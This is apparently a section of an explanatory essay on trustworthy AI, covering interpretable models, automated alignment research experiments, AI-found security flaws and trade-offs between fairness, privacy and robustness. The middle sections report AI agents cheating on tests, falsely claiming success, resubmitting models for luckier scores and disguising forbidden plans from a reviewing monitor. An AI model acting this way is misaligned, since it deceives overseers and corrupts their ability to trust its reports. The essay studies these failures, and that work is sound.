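A company can sometimes avoid needing a new method by choosing a model that people already know how to check. This is most practical when a decision depends on a modest number of clearly defined facts, as many decisions about loans, bail and equipment maintenance do. In these cases, a readable model often does about as well as a complex one.

Sanderson and colleagues note that developers can adjust the balance between accuracy and explainability by varying a model's complexity. A bank screening loan applicants could start with three rules, then try ten and then fifty, and stop when extra rules no longer prevent enough bad loans to justify the loss of clarity.

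Simple models are much less practical for camera images or free text, although they can still handle part of the task. For example, a language model could fill in eight fields from a nurse's notes, the nurse could confirm them, and a decision tree could then set the patient's urgency. Anyone could read the rules behind the decision, but it could still be wrong if the nurse missed a wrong entry. Casper and Mindermann list the related idea, for agents, of using AI systems that can't act on their own as safer guardrails for those that can.

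This remedy fails if people assume that simple models are safe. A linear model can have adversarial examples, and a short decision tree is easy to copy. A general rule favouring simple models could also harm patients if a complex model detected many more strokes.

### Which research can AI automate?

AI agents can already run experiments and write code, so they might do some of the neglected research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish "crisp" research tasks, with clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. They argue that automation is much riskier for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

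Formal proofs are the clearest example of a crisp task. An AI system writes a proof in a precise language, and an ordinary program called a proof checker checks that every step follows from the rules. Nobody has to trust the AI system or understand how it found the proof. The system can also fail thousands of times without doing harm, because the checker rejects every faulty attempt.

In some robustness research, an AI system could look for a proof that no permitted change to an image alters a classifier's label, or search for adversarial examples, which are easy to check by running the model on them. But people still have to define the permitted changes, and a valid proof about the wrong changes would give false assurance.

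Explanations are harder to automate because researchers have no agreed test for them. If people rated the explanations, an AI system trained on those ratings would learn to produce plausible ones, whether or not they were faithful. Bowkis and colleagues warn that such training leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Narrower questions are more suitable for automation. For instance, a program can check whether a classifier's label changes when someone edits a barrier out of the photograph.

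Using more AI reviewers may not solve the problem, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also cite evidence that current models can misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

### Automated safety research in 2026

In an experiment from April 2026, AI agents did far better than people on a well-defined version of a safety problem, but the improvement didn't carry over to a production model. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A method's score was the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak teacher and the fully trained strong model.

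Anthropic reports that two of its researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then gave the problem to a team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, as described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder, however, the gains disappeared when Anthropic tried the approach on a production model. The agents may have found methods that work mainly on the small models used in the experiment.

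Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, guarded against this more carefully in a larger experiment. They chose ten measurable failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and privacy violations. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper.
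2. A separate monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.
3. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. An evaluator scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.
5. The agent started again, for up to 48 hours.

The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements on the benchmarks, so agents couldn't succeed by ignoring the hardest test. If a method completely solved two of three kinds of jailbreak but did nothing about the third, its ordinary average would be 67%, but its geometric mean would be zero.

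For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which strongly supports using several tests.

The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people made proposals. On average, they overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The contest was unequal, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents had a clearer advantage in price, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

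Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Agents most often resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Some imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the researchers caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

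The experiment is good evidence that AI can improve a model's results on known failures. It is weaker evidence about security, because the jailbreak benchmarks used three fixed kinds of attack. A stronger attack might still succeed, as stronger attacks did against many defences for image classifiers.

People may still contribute most by choosing the tests. Chen and colleagues found that starting agents from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results, but people had already chosen the benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that had to create benchmarks, and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that current research agents were not good enough at locating "hacks", or ways of cheating a task. Cheap agents may therefore help less with explainability, which mainly lacks a convincing benchmark, than their success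 with jailbreaks suggests.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI may find problems faster than people can fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find security flaws in widely used software. By 2 November, the models had produced 37,966 possible findings, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed that 94.2% of those were real.

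The company also keeps a public ledger of the flaws. When the total was 26,153 findings, the security firm VulnCheck counted 2,736 in the ledger. Of these, 202 were marked as fixed and another 2,096 as reported to the software's maintainers, without a confirmed fix.

Anthropic's summary for 2 November is more favourable. It lists fixes for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%, compared with about 7% of the ledger entries in VulnCheck's earlier count. Maintainers had had more time by November, and the ledger may be slower to record fixes. Many reports were also recent, so maintainers may still deal with the rest. Companies with large security teams have responded faster. In an early update on the project, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

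Automated testing could create a worse backlog of unrepaired flaws in AI models than in ordinary software, because trained models are harder to repair. Funding for this testing would therefore need to come with money and staff for repairs. Otherwise, attackers could exploit the published flaws before they are fixed.

### Improving one property can harm another

Better methods, tests and incentives would still leave the problem that some improvements conflict. Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), in *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, tested this on models that classify gender from photographs of faces. They applied methods meant to improve one property at a time, and measured the effects on the others across four datasets:

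| Change to training | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Privacy | Accuracy, explainability and fairness |
| Training for fairness | Fairness, but only in the most biased models | Explainability and robustness |
| Local Gradient Alignment | Explainability and robustness | Accuracy, privacy and fairness |
| Data augmentation | Robustness, explainability and accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

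Differential privacy had mixed effects on robustness, and Stanford HAI reports that it cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. Data augmentation, which adds varied versions of the training images, had the fewest side effects. No method improved all four of fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness.

The data augmentation result is encouraging because it shows that accuracy, robustness and explainability can improve together. But the experiment covered only one task, and its explainability scores depend on measures that researchers still dispute. Training on random noise did little against a determined attacker, and training on more varied images may not help much either.

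Stanford HAI also describes a comparison of 11 language models by Cecchini and colleagues. GPT-4 had the highest average score for robustness, 0.91 out of 1, while Llama 2 7B had the highest for avoiding toxic output, 0.98. Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 for avoiding toxic output. This is weaker evidence of a conflict, because the models differed in many ways and their developers may have had different priorities.

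Conflicts are nevertheless common. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, examined all ten pairs among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement, and described how they can interact harmfully. Wasif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, found that privacy protection can reduce fairness and that training for fairness can weaken privacy. Sanderson and colleagues add that openness can conflict with security, because information about how a system works can help malicious users exploit it. A developer may be able to reduce that conflict by giving auditors more detail than it gives the public.

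A leaderboard for robustness alone could therefore repeat the mistake of accuracy leaderboards by rewarding gains that make a model less private or fair. Test organisers could instead set a minimum for every property and rank only the models that meet them all, much as Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability. The minimums would have to depend on how the model is used, since one that reads road signs needs far less privacy protection than one that reads medical records. Stanford HAI notes that no shared framework yet measures these trade-offs, so it is hard to tell whether developers are getting better at managing them.
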